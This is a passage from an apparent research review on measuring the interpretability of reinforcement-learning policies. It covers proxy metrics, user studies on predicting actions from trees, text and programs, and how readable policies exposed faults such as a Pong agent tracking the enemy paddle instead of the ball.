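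Running time and file size rank the policies differently. Trees run faster than neural networks because a tree follows a single path for each action, while a network uses all its weights. Trees are therefore more interpretable by running time, but a network can be more interpretable by file size than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Kohler and colleagues also compared these scores with how well the policies performed. The best compromise between the two was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Some compact policies solved Pong, where the state consists of 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, where it consists of 180. They take this as evidence that interpretable policies are hard to find when the state is large. The evidence is weak, because they tried only a few kinds of policy with a few training runs each. A larger tree or a program with better building blocks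 might still solve Seaquest.

### What the agreement with earlier studies establishes

Kohler and colleagues validated their measures without new participants, by comparing them with the conclusions of earlier user studies. Most of those studies were of classifiers, which sort cases into categories and don't act over time. The studies found that people understand trees more easily than equations, and that a model's size affects how interpretable people find it.

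This is a weak test because either ordering of trees and networks would have supported the method. Running time ranks trees ahead of networks, which agrees with the studies. File size sometimes ranks networks ahead, and Kohler and colleagues count this as agreement too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. They also used the finding about model size to reject running times measured on policies they had not unfolded, so it can't be independent evidence for the running times of the unfolded policies.

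Their scores give a repeatable measure of how much calculation a policy requires and how much text it contains, on a scale that covers trees, formulas and networks. This is useful for ruling policies out, since nobody will trace a million multiplications by hand. The scores are much less useful for policies that are short enough to read. If the nine numbers in the car's policy were scattered at random among its three lines, the program would run just as fast and take up about as many bytes. But the original numbers follow a pattern that a reader could learn. Near the bottom of the valley, at most speeds, the policy pushes the car the way it is already moving. Clearer code can even score worse on file size, because "velocity" takes more bytes than `s[1]`.

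Computers and people also differ in which operations take them longer. Python takes about as long to multiply 30.830 by 0.03 as to check whether 0.03 is greater than 0, while most people would need far longer for the multiplication.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test of such a measure on people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They counted the operations a model performs on a given input, and predicted in advance that a higher count would make people slower and less accurate. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. Each person filled in blanks to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all classifiers with yes-or-no answers and meaningless inputs. Participants then saw a slightly changed input and had to give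 the new answer without blanks for a fresh calculation.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the last figure in the table is not reliably above that. With all three kinds of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Only the decision trees showed a clear fall in accuracy as the number of operations rose. The other two kinds each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so Slack and colleagues could not separate the effect of the count from that of the kind of model.

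An operation count may predict how long people take better than it predicts whether they are right. Slack and colleagues cite six earlier experiments, with 900 people in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed readers down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. In a study of formulas, complexity also did not predict accuracy.

### How long a proof takes

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring interpretability by how much computation it takes to verify a property of the model. For LunarLander, the property might be that the policy never pushes the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. Software either proves the property or finds a state that violates it.

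Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each environment and timed the proofs. They did this only for neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. Verification was exponentially faster for the networks that their other two measures rated as more interpretable, which they present as further validation. But all three measures depend on the size of the network, so they would agree even if none of them were related to how well people understand a policy. Verification time still matters, because a proof that the lander never pushes itself into the ground is valuable whether or not anyone understands the policy.

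### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues designed a measure that depends on a program's meaning as well as its length. One copy of GPT-4 reads the program and explains it in ordinary language. The instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions, and a second copy checks for jargon. A third copy tries to rebuild the program from only the explanation and a description of the programming language. The score, called LINT, is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the best of five reconstructions.

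LINT was tested on programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. Twenty programs written by a search algorithm were made harder to read by adding lines that have no effect. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Version of the program | Same action |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 |
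| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 |

A randomly chosen program from the same set agrees with the original 0.733 of the time, partly because many actions in this game are workers gathering resources. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was therefore no closer to the original than a randomly chosen one. Agreement also fell for ten programs written by people, from 0.98 to 0.85.

The experiment assumes that people find the padded programs harder to read. This is plausible, but then a simple count of lines would have ranked the versions just as well. To show that LINT measures more than length, Bashir and colleagues would need programs of equal length that people understand to different degrees. They acknowledge that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, and that user studies should remain the gold standard.

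### A mental-effort score for behaviour trees

In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn game-playing agents into behaviour trees, which arrange actions into plans and backup plans. They shorten the trees using depth and number of nodes as a proxy for the mental load on a reader. Their "mental effort metric" instead comes from ten participants, who filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, after answering single-choice questions about the agent.

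Wan and colleagues divide the percentage of correct answers by the effort score. With their behaviour trees, people answered 85% of the questions correctly and the effort score was 40, a ratio of 2.13. With ordinary decision trees, the figures were 70% and 50, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio can hide poor understanding, because an explanation that people found half as tiring as the behaviour trees (an effort score of 20) would get the same ratio if they answered only 42.5% of the questions correctly.

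### Language models in place of participants

Researchers could run a study without recruiting anyone if a language model answered its questions the way people do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tested this by repeating an earlier experiment about two kinds of explanation with seven models. The best model reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical results. The models did well at predicting the AI system's output and worst on confidence ratings.

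*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. The test compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation across all models and studies was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

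| What people did in the original study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned from explained examples, then predicted new cases | 0.71 |
| Classified cases with advice from an AI system | 0.67 |
| Improved a model by editing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a refused loan | 0.51 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The three studies in the middle of the table compared only three conditions each, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would reach a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order half the time, in three of the six possible orders. The learning study still gives some support, because eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and guessing would produce two or three.

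Kenny and colleagues explain when models' scores should put explanations in the same order as people's scores do, even though the scores themselves differ. In the learning study, people averaged 63.6% with the best explanations and 59.0% with none. If a model scores 30 points higher than people in both conditions, the order stays the same. If it scores 30 points higher with the best explanations and 36 points higher with none, it gets 93.6% and 95.0%, and the order reverses. The method is therefore least reliable where the differences between explanations' scores are small.

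Language models can also be too accurate to reveal differences in interpretability. In one text-classification task, they did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. Tracing a written policy could easily have the same problem. A language model that traced both a tree and a small network without mistakes would score the same on both, whereas Slack and colleagues' participants got 77% right on the tree and 60% on the network.

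Other recent tests gave mixed results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which covers a range of human experiments, found only limited and inconsistent agreement between simulated and real participants, and larger models did not reliably do better. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's ratings of explanations with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.69. But these ratings are opinions about qualities such as clarity, and people can find an explanation clear without being able to predict anything from it. The model's ratings of how faithful an explanation was were almost unrelated (−0.13) to the results of a test that removes the inputs ranked as important and measures the effect on the output.

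Kenny and colleagues adapted five studies, none of which involved an agent's policy. They recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people. Similarly, *ConSim* (2025) uses simulated readers to compare explanations of classifiers, and treats the simulation as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

### How to validate a proxy

To validate a proxy for the interpretability of policies, researchers would need a large set of policies and a group of readers for each. They would record how often the readers are right and how long they take, then correlate both with the proxy across the policies. They would have to do this separately for tracing an action and for predicting behaviour over time, since a proxy could work for only one of them.

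The set should include trees, formulas and networks that overlap in size. Suppose that three trees have running times of 1, 2 and 3 and that readers get 90%, 92% and 91% right, while three networks have times of 10, 11 and 12 and readers get 60%, 62% and 61% right. The rank correlation between time and accuracy is −0.66 across all six policies, but +0.5 within each group, so within a group the slower policies are if anything better understood. Running time looks like a useful proxy across the six only because the trees are both faster and better understood than the networks. Comparing a more elaborate proxy with a crude one, such as line count, would show whether it adds anything.

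The researchers would also need policies that were not used to design the proxy, preferably from a different game and including a kind they had not used before. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, show how to separate design from testing. They wrote 200 questions to test whether a language model can work out what a statistical model does from its printed description. They had an AI agent design new models to score well on 43 of these, then used the other 157 to check that the improvement was general. Their stated aim was to make models that AI agents can interpret, so their results don't show that people would find the new models easier to understand.

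A proxy that passes could still fail once people optimise it. Singh and colleagues had to tell their agent not to write the answers to the questions into the printed descriptions. Bashir and colleagues similarly warn against using LINT as a training target, because the explanations could become coded instructions for rebuilding the program. If researchers select policies by their proxy score, they need to test those policies on people again.

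## Whether people can predict actions from a written policy

The most direct test of whether a policy is readable is to give it to people and ask what the agent will do in a given state. In some experiments, participants receive the state as a few numbers and only have to trace the policy. In others, they watch the agent and have to work out the policy's inputs from the scene, then predict several actions in a row. The second task is closer to what someone working with an agent would have to do.

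### Working through a policy by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to work through three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next test. Each participant traced all three policies for five states each while being timed, and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

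The tree and the list came from the paper's own training method. During training, each test multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and gives an answer anywhere between yes and no. Silva and colleagues then turn each one into an ordinary test by keeping only the input with the largest weight and dividing the threshold by that weight. With made-up numbers, "0.1 × position + 2 × angle > 0.1" becomes "angle > 0.05". After this conversion, the tree still scored 499.5 out of 500 on average, but the list dropped from 500 to 414.4.

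Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them. Ranking the three policies by time gave nearly the same order for each person. Friedman's test, which compares these rankings, gave 26. It would have given 30 if all 15 people had the same order, and 0 if the three policies had the same average rank.

Silva and colleagues do not report how many of the predictions were right. They used the ratings to test whether a policy was interpretable and the times to test whether it was efficient, so someone who misread the tree quickly and felt sure of the answer would have counted in the tree's favour on both measures. The cart has only two actions, left and right, so guessing would give the right answer about half the time.

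A network calculated by hand is also a questionable comparison. Silva and colleagues made the network easier to calculate by reducing each weight to one of two values. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up on it, so the real difference in effort is probably larger than the one in the study. But the simplification also meant that participants traced a different network from the one that had learned to balance the pole.

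In another respect the network was harder to read than it had to be. It had no hidden layers and no activation functions, the steps that allow a network to do more than add up weighted inputs. With two actions, such a network always reduces to a single weighted sum. Qian and colleagues print a formula of this kind as a surrogate for an agent on the same task:

```
0.508 + 0.892 × position + 5.57 × velocity + 38.7 × angle + 5.94 × angular velocity
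```

Action 0 pushes left and action 1 pushes right, and the surrogate takes whichever number is closer to the formula's result. Suppose the cart is at 0.1 and moving left at 0.2, while the pole leans right by 0.05 and is falling further right at 0.1. The formula gives 2.01, which is closer to 1, so the surrogate pushes the cart right. Because all the weights are positive, a reader can see without calculating anything that the result rises, favoring a push to the right, as the pole leans further right or falls faster in that direction.

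A fairer test would compare the tree with a formula like this one and count the right answers. The tree might still win, since Slack and colleagues' participants traced trees more accurately than logistic regressions, which are also weighted sums. But the comparison would leave out what people do when they have no written policy. They watch the agent and form an impression of how it behaves, and rarely calculate a network's output by hand.

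### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, started from that impression. They recruited 231 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a simulated car driving through traffic on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a full three-level tree with seven tests and eight leaves. It was one of 200 driving policies that people had specified for an earlier study, not one that an agent had learned.

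Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

- a tree diagram
- a basic text, which a template produced from the tree
- a modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four describe the same policy with perfect fidelity and contain the same tests, so a proxy measure that counts tests would score them equally. Any difference in how well people predict the car's actions must come from the presentation or from chance differences between the groups of roughly 58 people.

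The experiment ran as follows:

1. The participant watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended either in a crash or at a finish line.
2. The participant watched four further clips of eight seconds each. After each one they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence.
3. They answered the same four questions again, this time with the written policy.
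4. They filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and whether they would want to use the system.

This is harder than tracing because the participants did not get the distance to the next car as a number, and each option combined several actions. Most people also have firm ideas about how a car should drive, and they have to use the written policy to correct those ideas where the simulated car behaves differently.

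Tambwekar and Gombolay measured success by the number of right answers in step 3 and by a score that also takes confidence into account:

```
score = Σ c(after) × δ(after) − Σ c(before) × δ(before)
```

Each sum runs over the four questions. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence, from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". Someone who first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6, has a first sum of 0. If they then get three right and one wrong, all with a confidence of 0.8, the second sum is 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6, and the score is also 1.6. The table gives the significant differences between formats, estimated by regression.

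| Measure | Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of four | Tree over modified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Right answers out of four | Tree over basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Right answers weighted by confidence | Tree over modified text | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Right answers weighted by confidence | Tree over basic text | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Score (from −8 to 8) | Tree over modified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
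| Score (from −8 to 8) | Program over modified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |

People who had the tree answered over one more question correctly, out of four, than people who had the same policy as text. Allowing for sampling error, the tree's advantage over the modified text is plausibly between 0.5 and 2.0 questions. The number of right answers is easier to interpret than the score, which can rise even when the predictions don't improve. A participant who gets three answers right both times but raises their confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 0.8 points.

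Tambwekar and Gombolay did not test why the tree worked better than the text. One plausible reason is that a tree lets readers ignore half of the remaining policy after each test, while readers of the text have to search for the sentence that applies. One participant complained that the modified text used separate sentences for left and right when it could have combined them. Simplifying the wording also did not help people use the text, as the tree outperformed the basic and modified versions by about the same margin.

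These results are stronger evidence for differences between formats than for the claim that a written policy helps. Participants saw the same four clips twice, and no group answered the questions a second time without a policy, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the clips again. This should affect all four groups about equally, so it does not undermine the tree's advantage over text. The estimates in the table show that people with the tree predicted the car's actions better than the others did, but not whether they predicted them well. The study asked only four questions about one small policy, so the result may not carry over to larger trees, and different clips could have changed it.

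### Experience with computers and the effect of a crash

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science, and experience changed which format helped. People with little experience did relatively better with the modified text. Their score with the text relative to the tree was 2.16 points higher than that of experienced participants, and their score with the text relative to the program was 1.44 points higher.

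The size of the tree's lead among beginners depends on which participants the table's estimates describe. If 2.52 is the lead among experienced participants, as it would be if one regression produced both numbers and used that group as its baseline, the tree's lead among beginners is only 0.36 points and the program's lead disappears. If 2.52 is an average over all participants, about 80% of whom were beginners, the tree's lead among beginners is still about 2.1 points. The conclusion that trees work best is therefore much better supported for programmers than for the general public. Tambwekar and Gombolay also relied on participants' own ratings of their experience, and plan to use a short quiz in future.

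People's existing skills seem to matter more here than how they think they learn. Participants also reported whether they preferred to learn from pictures or from words, and this preference made no significant difference to the ratings or the predictions.

A bad first impression can apparently make people like an agent less without making them worse at predicting it. Participants who saw the car crash in the opening video had a significantly worse attitude towards the system than those who saw it reach the finish line, but the ending made no significant difference to their prediction scores or to how useful or easy to use they found the system. The same policy produced both videos, so the crash gave participants no reason to think that the car followed different rules. The ending may also have affected their trust, but the trust data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, and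 Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

### The format people prefer

In the questionnaire, participants rated the modified text as significantly more useful than both the tree and the program, although it had helped them less with their predictions. One statement they rated was that using the system would improve their performance. By then they had answered four questions on which their performance could have improved, but the procedure included no feedback on whether their answers were right.

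Participants preferred text to the tree only on perceived usefulness. They rated the tree and both texts significantly easier to use than the program, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. Participants also wanted to use the program less than the modified text. No format had a significant effect on trust. Participants underestimated how much the tree helped, though they did not find it especially hard to use. The questionnaire's statements were about an "explainable agent", so some participants may have rated the car's driving rather than the explanation.

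Familiar prose might feel more informative than a diagram. A reader can find every sentence in a paragraph about lanes and speeds clear without noticing that they could not combine those sentences into a prediction. This is a guess, but it fits the gap between the ratings and the results.

Participants' comments show that a policy can be useless to someone when its format doesn't suit them. One person said that the program made them doubt their first choice. Another, who preferred visual learning, relied on the video instead of the text, and so made their predictions without the policy that the experiment was meant to test. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should adapt the format to the user. This is sensible if designers choose the format that helps each person predict the agent, but riskier if they only ask people what they like. The paper cites an experiment with a system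 that adapted its explanations to each user. People followed bad advice significantly less often when the system balanced preference against performance than when it used preference alone.

The same gap limits what researchers can conclude from opinions about symbolic policies. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a method called INTERPRETER, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy. Their ratings help show which format practitioners would choose to work with, but nobody tested whether they could predict the paddle's movements. The ratings are also weak evidence of how other readers would judge the same policies, because in the driving study, experience with computer science made people more favourable towards programs compared with text. The INTERPRETER paper's edited programs are a different kind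 of evidence, because an edit's effect on the agent's performance can be measured.

### A tree over unnamed features

In the driving study, participants could connect every test to something on the road. The ReShap study instead used a Ms. Pac-Man tree whose inputs are numbers from inside a neural network. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people the tree and the input values for four states, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded their answers and the time taken. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

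*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the project, which had the same design with 30 participants, all of whom had some training in reinforcement learning. This version built its tree differently. Qian and colleagues grouped the states the agent visited by how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice, picked one state near the boundary between each pair of groups, and recorded the original network's action there. Nine groups give 36 pairs, so the tree was fitted to 36 states rather than to every state the agent visited.

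This earlier tree matters because the questions printed in the ReShap paper appear to belong to it. They supply these values:

| Question | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Feature 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,909.6 | 2,007.8 | 15,111.7 |
| 2 | 6,187.5 | 765.0 | 6,892.5 |
| 3 | 4,254.2 | 1,093.9 | 24,553.4 |
| 4 | 8,804.4 | 0.0 | 21,856.0 |

The ReShap paper states that the questions are based on the tree it prints, but a participant could not take the first step through that tree. The tree's first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and none of the four questions gives a value for feature 13. The path that the paper traces through the tree then uses features 7 and 11, which are also missing from the questions.

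With the earlier tree, the values make sense. Its worked example tests features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds in the thousands. Question 2 can serve as an illustration:

1. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, which is at most 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 765.0, which is at most 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 6,187.5, which is at most 6,694.6, so take action 7.

Qian and colleagues most likely replaced the tree but kept the old questions when they changed their method. This may just be an editing mistake, but it leaves unclear which tree the 50 participants saw, and readers cannot check the participants' answers against the tree in the paper. The paper charts the answers, times and trust ratings but gives no overall accuracy figure.

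Even high accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the comprehension task had no comparison group, such as one using a different tree, a formula or the same tree with meaningful names. Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. The earlier paper claims a substantial improvement in people's understanding of the agent's behaviour, which cannot be shown without a comparison. Both papers acknowledge that one game and one tree are a narrow basis, and list testing more kinds of policy as future work.

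Participants also have almost no basis for their trust ratings. The highest rating means that the participant would fully rely on the tree's decisions, but tracing four actions through unnamed features doesn't show people whether those actions are good for Ms. Pac-Man. A high rating might mean only that the instructions were clear and the arithmetic worked out.

### Why tracing is different from understanding

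If every participant had answered all four questions correctly, they would have shown that they can compare numbers and follow branches. But they would still not know whether Ms. Pac-Man runs away from ghosts, because neither the tree nor the questions mention ghosts.

The Pong policy from the first section shows the difference on a smaller scale. Here it is with its names removed:

```
if F1 − F2 > 4:          take action 2
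else if F1 − F2 < −4:    take action 5
else:                    take action 0
```

If F1 is 62 and F2 is 48, the difference is 14 and the agent takes action 2. These are the same steps that send the paddle up in the original version. Two groups, each given one version, could both trace the policy perfectly in every state. But only the group with the names could tell that the game is Pong, work out that the paddle follows the ball, or suspect that a fast, steep shot will get past it. A test that only asks people to trace the policy would not measure this difference.

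A person can also understand a policy without tracing it. Someone who has never seen the policy but has watched the paddle for a minute may predict that it will follow the ball. They could not say that the paddle stays still when the difference is 4 or less, but they would probably do well on questions about where it will end up.

Supporters of object-centric policies could object that ReShap is an extreme case, since the whole purpose of using objects is to have named inputs. This is partly right, because names can help readers connect the policy with the game, and participants in the driving study had to make such a connection to use the policy at all. But a tracing task does not show whether readers have made it. When the question supplies 62 and 48, a participant can subtract one from the other without thinking about balls or paddles, whatever the variables are called. A study would have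 to change the task as well as the names, for example by showing a scene instead of the numbers.

Tracing accuracy is still worth measuring, because people who cannot work out an action with the policy and its inputs in front of them are unlikely to use the policy correctly for anything harder. Researchers cannot assume that people can do this, since nearly a quarter of the answers in Slack and colleagues' study were wrong even for decision trees.

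### Tracing for audit and accountability

A person may also need to trace a policy even when they don't need to predict the agent. Silva and colleagues argue that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, human operators must be able to follow a procedure step by step or hold a machine accountable. After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the system took a particular action. The state was recorded, so the investigator can work through the policy slowly and check the result.

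One of ReShap's LunarLander examples shows what such an inquiry could establish. The craft's vertical velocity is −0.580, which means that it is falling, and its angular velocity is −0.050. The tree fires the main engine after three tests:

1. The vertical velocity is at most −0.05.
2. The angular velocity is at most 0.02.
3. The vertical velocity is at most −0.1.

The third condition implies the first, so the explanation is that the craft was falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity was at most 0.02. An investigator can confirm both facts from the record. They can also see that an angular velocity of 0.03 would have led to a different branch, and ask an engineer whether 0.02 is a sensible limit.

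A tree's record of how an action came about is short enough for an outsider to check and dispute, although a computer can trace the tree faster and more reliably than a person. Engineers can also get a complete record from a neural network by replaying its calculation exactly, but that record consists of thousands of multiplications. A court or a regulator could examine a tree's two thresholds without relying on the developer's interpretation, but could not do the same with the multiplications.

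This works only if the tree is the policy that acted. ReShap's LunarLander tree is only a surrogate for the network that flew the craft, and the network may have chosen the same action for other reasons. The inputs must also have meanings, and those in the Ms. Pac-Man tree don't.

When a policy meets both conditions, an auditor can sometimes establish facts about all of its behaviour without tracing any particular case. Silva and colleagues trained a tree to steer drones over two simulated wildfires that always spread from the southeast to the northwest. The resulting policy checks how far away the fires are to the north and west. It never moves a drone south or east, which anyone can confirm by reading the actions at the leaves. A fire crew that knew this would have good reason not to rely on the drones if the wind changed direction.

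## Whether people can find the faults in a policy they can read

People can trace a policy without error and still not notice that it is bad. The wildfire policy's weakness was easy to spot because no leaf sent the drones south or east. Other faults are harder to see because every test in the policy looks sensible and the agent usually does well. The best evidence that readable policies can expose such faults comes from Pong.

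### A shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced SCoBots, agents that take a list of objects from OCAtari and use fixed functions to calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then distills it into a decision tree. When the researchers followed the tree's path for one state in Pong, they saw that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

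The agent had learned a *shortcut*, meaning it relied on a feature that went along with the right one in training but can fail elsewhere. The researchers then found that the enemy follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the enemy and the ball are almost perfectly correlated, so an agent that copies the enemy nearly always does what an agent that follows the ball would do. The enemy may even be more reliable to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

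To test their reading of the tree, the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it go on playing. The agent's score dropped to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary neural agents trained on pixels, although their *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of the input that most affected a network's output, had not revealed the problem. In Pong, the maps marked both paddles and the ball, as one would hope for a competent player. They show which objects matter to the network but not how it uses them, whereas a reader of the tree could see which two heights the agent compared.

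Removing the enemy from the SCoBot's inputs fixed the fault. An agent trained this way could play whether or not the enemy was visible, by returning steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach.

The researchers formed a hypothesis by reading the tree and confirmed it by hiding the enemy. The test itself didn't require a tree, and it would have exposed the fault in the neural agents without one. But reading the tree helped them choose what to test, out of the many things in Pong they could have hidden or changed, and this helped with the neural agents too. They describe the fault as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field.

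A reader who sees the word "enemy" in a tree can still miss the fault. Good players watch their opponent so that they can aim away from it, so a reader could easily take a test that mentions the enemy for a sign of skill. To recognise the fault, the reader has to notice that the enemy's height has replaced the ball's and know that the two nearly always agree. The tree doesn't show that they agree, because that depends on how the enemy moves in the game.

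### Repairs made by editing a line

Once someone has found a fault, a written policy can make it easy to repair. The Pong program in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* uses the enemy's vertical position in one of its six tests. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program did as well as the original in normal Pong, and it avoided the original's drop in performance in a version where the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. The SCoBots researchers had to train a new agent to repair the same fault.

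In Seaquest, the agent earns points for shooting enemies but, according to the INTERPRETER researchers, none for bringing divers back to the surface, which is the aim of the game in the manual. The original program therefore rarely brought any back. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The condition presumably holds whenever the first diver in the list is present, because a missing object would have a position of 0. With this line, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before. The effect is very large, but the measure is lenient because it requires only one diver. According to the manual, players should retrieve as many divers as they can, and a submarine that heads for the surface as soon as it has one could pass this test while saving far fewer than a good player.

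These edits are better evidence that people can fix faults than that they can find them. The Pong fault was already known from the work on SCoBots before INTERPRETER, and anyone watching Seaquest can see that the submarine doesn't bring its divers up. The work on SCoBots also corrected a fault in Kangaroo that a viewer would have noticed without a tree. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but agents earned more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An extra reward for getting closer to the joey solved the problem.

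### Readers who built the method

The people who found or repaired these faults had designed the methods that produced the policies. They knew the games well and could take as long as they liked. They had no control group, such as people who looked for the Pong fault with only a video or a saliency map, and they didn't count the faulty trees they had read without noticing anything. The cases show that someone can find a fault by reading a policy, but not how often people will. Researchers may also be poor judges of their own understanding. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to develop.

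Besides the ratings of Pong policies by 19 practitioners, INTERPRETER reports that an agricultural scientist looked at a short program distilled from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The scientist confirmed that the program relies on the inputs that ought to matter. But the program chose exactly the same amounts of fertiliser as the human rule, so the distillation had introduced no fault for the scientist to find. One of the program's tests is whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and an agronomist could approve of both inputs without noticing if that threshold were wrong.

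### Judging rules for capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people who had no part in writing an agent's rules can find the faults in them. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for what must be true at which times. Robotics researchers use it to prescribe an agent's behaviour or to learn a description of it from examples, and they often call the result interpretable. A rule of this kind is a *specification*. It limits what the agent may do, whereas a policy chooses each action. Here is an invented one:

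```
G[0,30] (distance to red > 1)   and   F[0,20] (at the flag)
```

G means "always", F means "at some point", and the brackets give the time steps each covers. So the blue agent must stay more than one cell away from the red agent from step 0 to step 30, and it must be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps.

Participants saw a map with the starting positions for a simple game of capture the flag, together with a rule. To win, the blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that obeys the rule, and they had three options:

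- valid
- invalid, because no plan can obey the rule
- invalid, because a plan can obey the rule and still lose

On most maps the invented rule would allow a loss, because the agent could reach the flag at step 12 and stay there. If the flag were 25 steps away, no plan could obey the rule. If the rule also required the agent to be at home at some point between steps 20 and 30, it would normally be valid.

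The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 of 60 cases. The rules appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text without the symbols, and as decision trees. Participants received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each right answer, and the top scorer received another $25.

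Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random would give 33%, but because half of the rules were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Siu and colleagues do not make this calculation. However, participants had no way of knowing that half of the rules were valid. Those who correctly judged a rule to be invalid but chose the wrong reason also got no credit, so the 45% understates how well people could tell valid rules from invalid ones.

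The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average. Participants were right much more often than wrong when a rule was valid, but the reverse was true when a rule allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This would be a sensible way to check whether blue *can* win, but it cannot show that the rule also lets blue lose. Participants may also have done well on valid rules partly because they tended to answer "valid", so their success on those rules is not a clean measure of skill.

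Participants were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who had that familiarity were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, so an expert's confidence that a rule was safe was little help in telling whether it was.

Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of the format or of the rule's complexity. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not measurably improve their answers, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only problem. Format could still matter. People in the driving study predicted the car's actions better with a tree than with text, and a task this hard could hide a similar advantage. The rules also varied little in complexity, from 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards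 more errors on the more complex ones.

They also checked whether other researchers had evidence for calling such rules interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made the claim for temporal logic. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which a computer learns a temporal rule from a teacher who labels examples and answers questions in ordinary language, but it still leaves a study with human users to future work.

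### Whether training helps

Most of the participants in the capture-the-flag study were new to formal logic, so their low scores could reflect a lack of training. Earlier studies tested people with some training.

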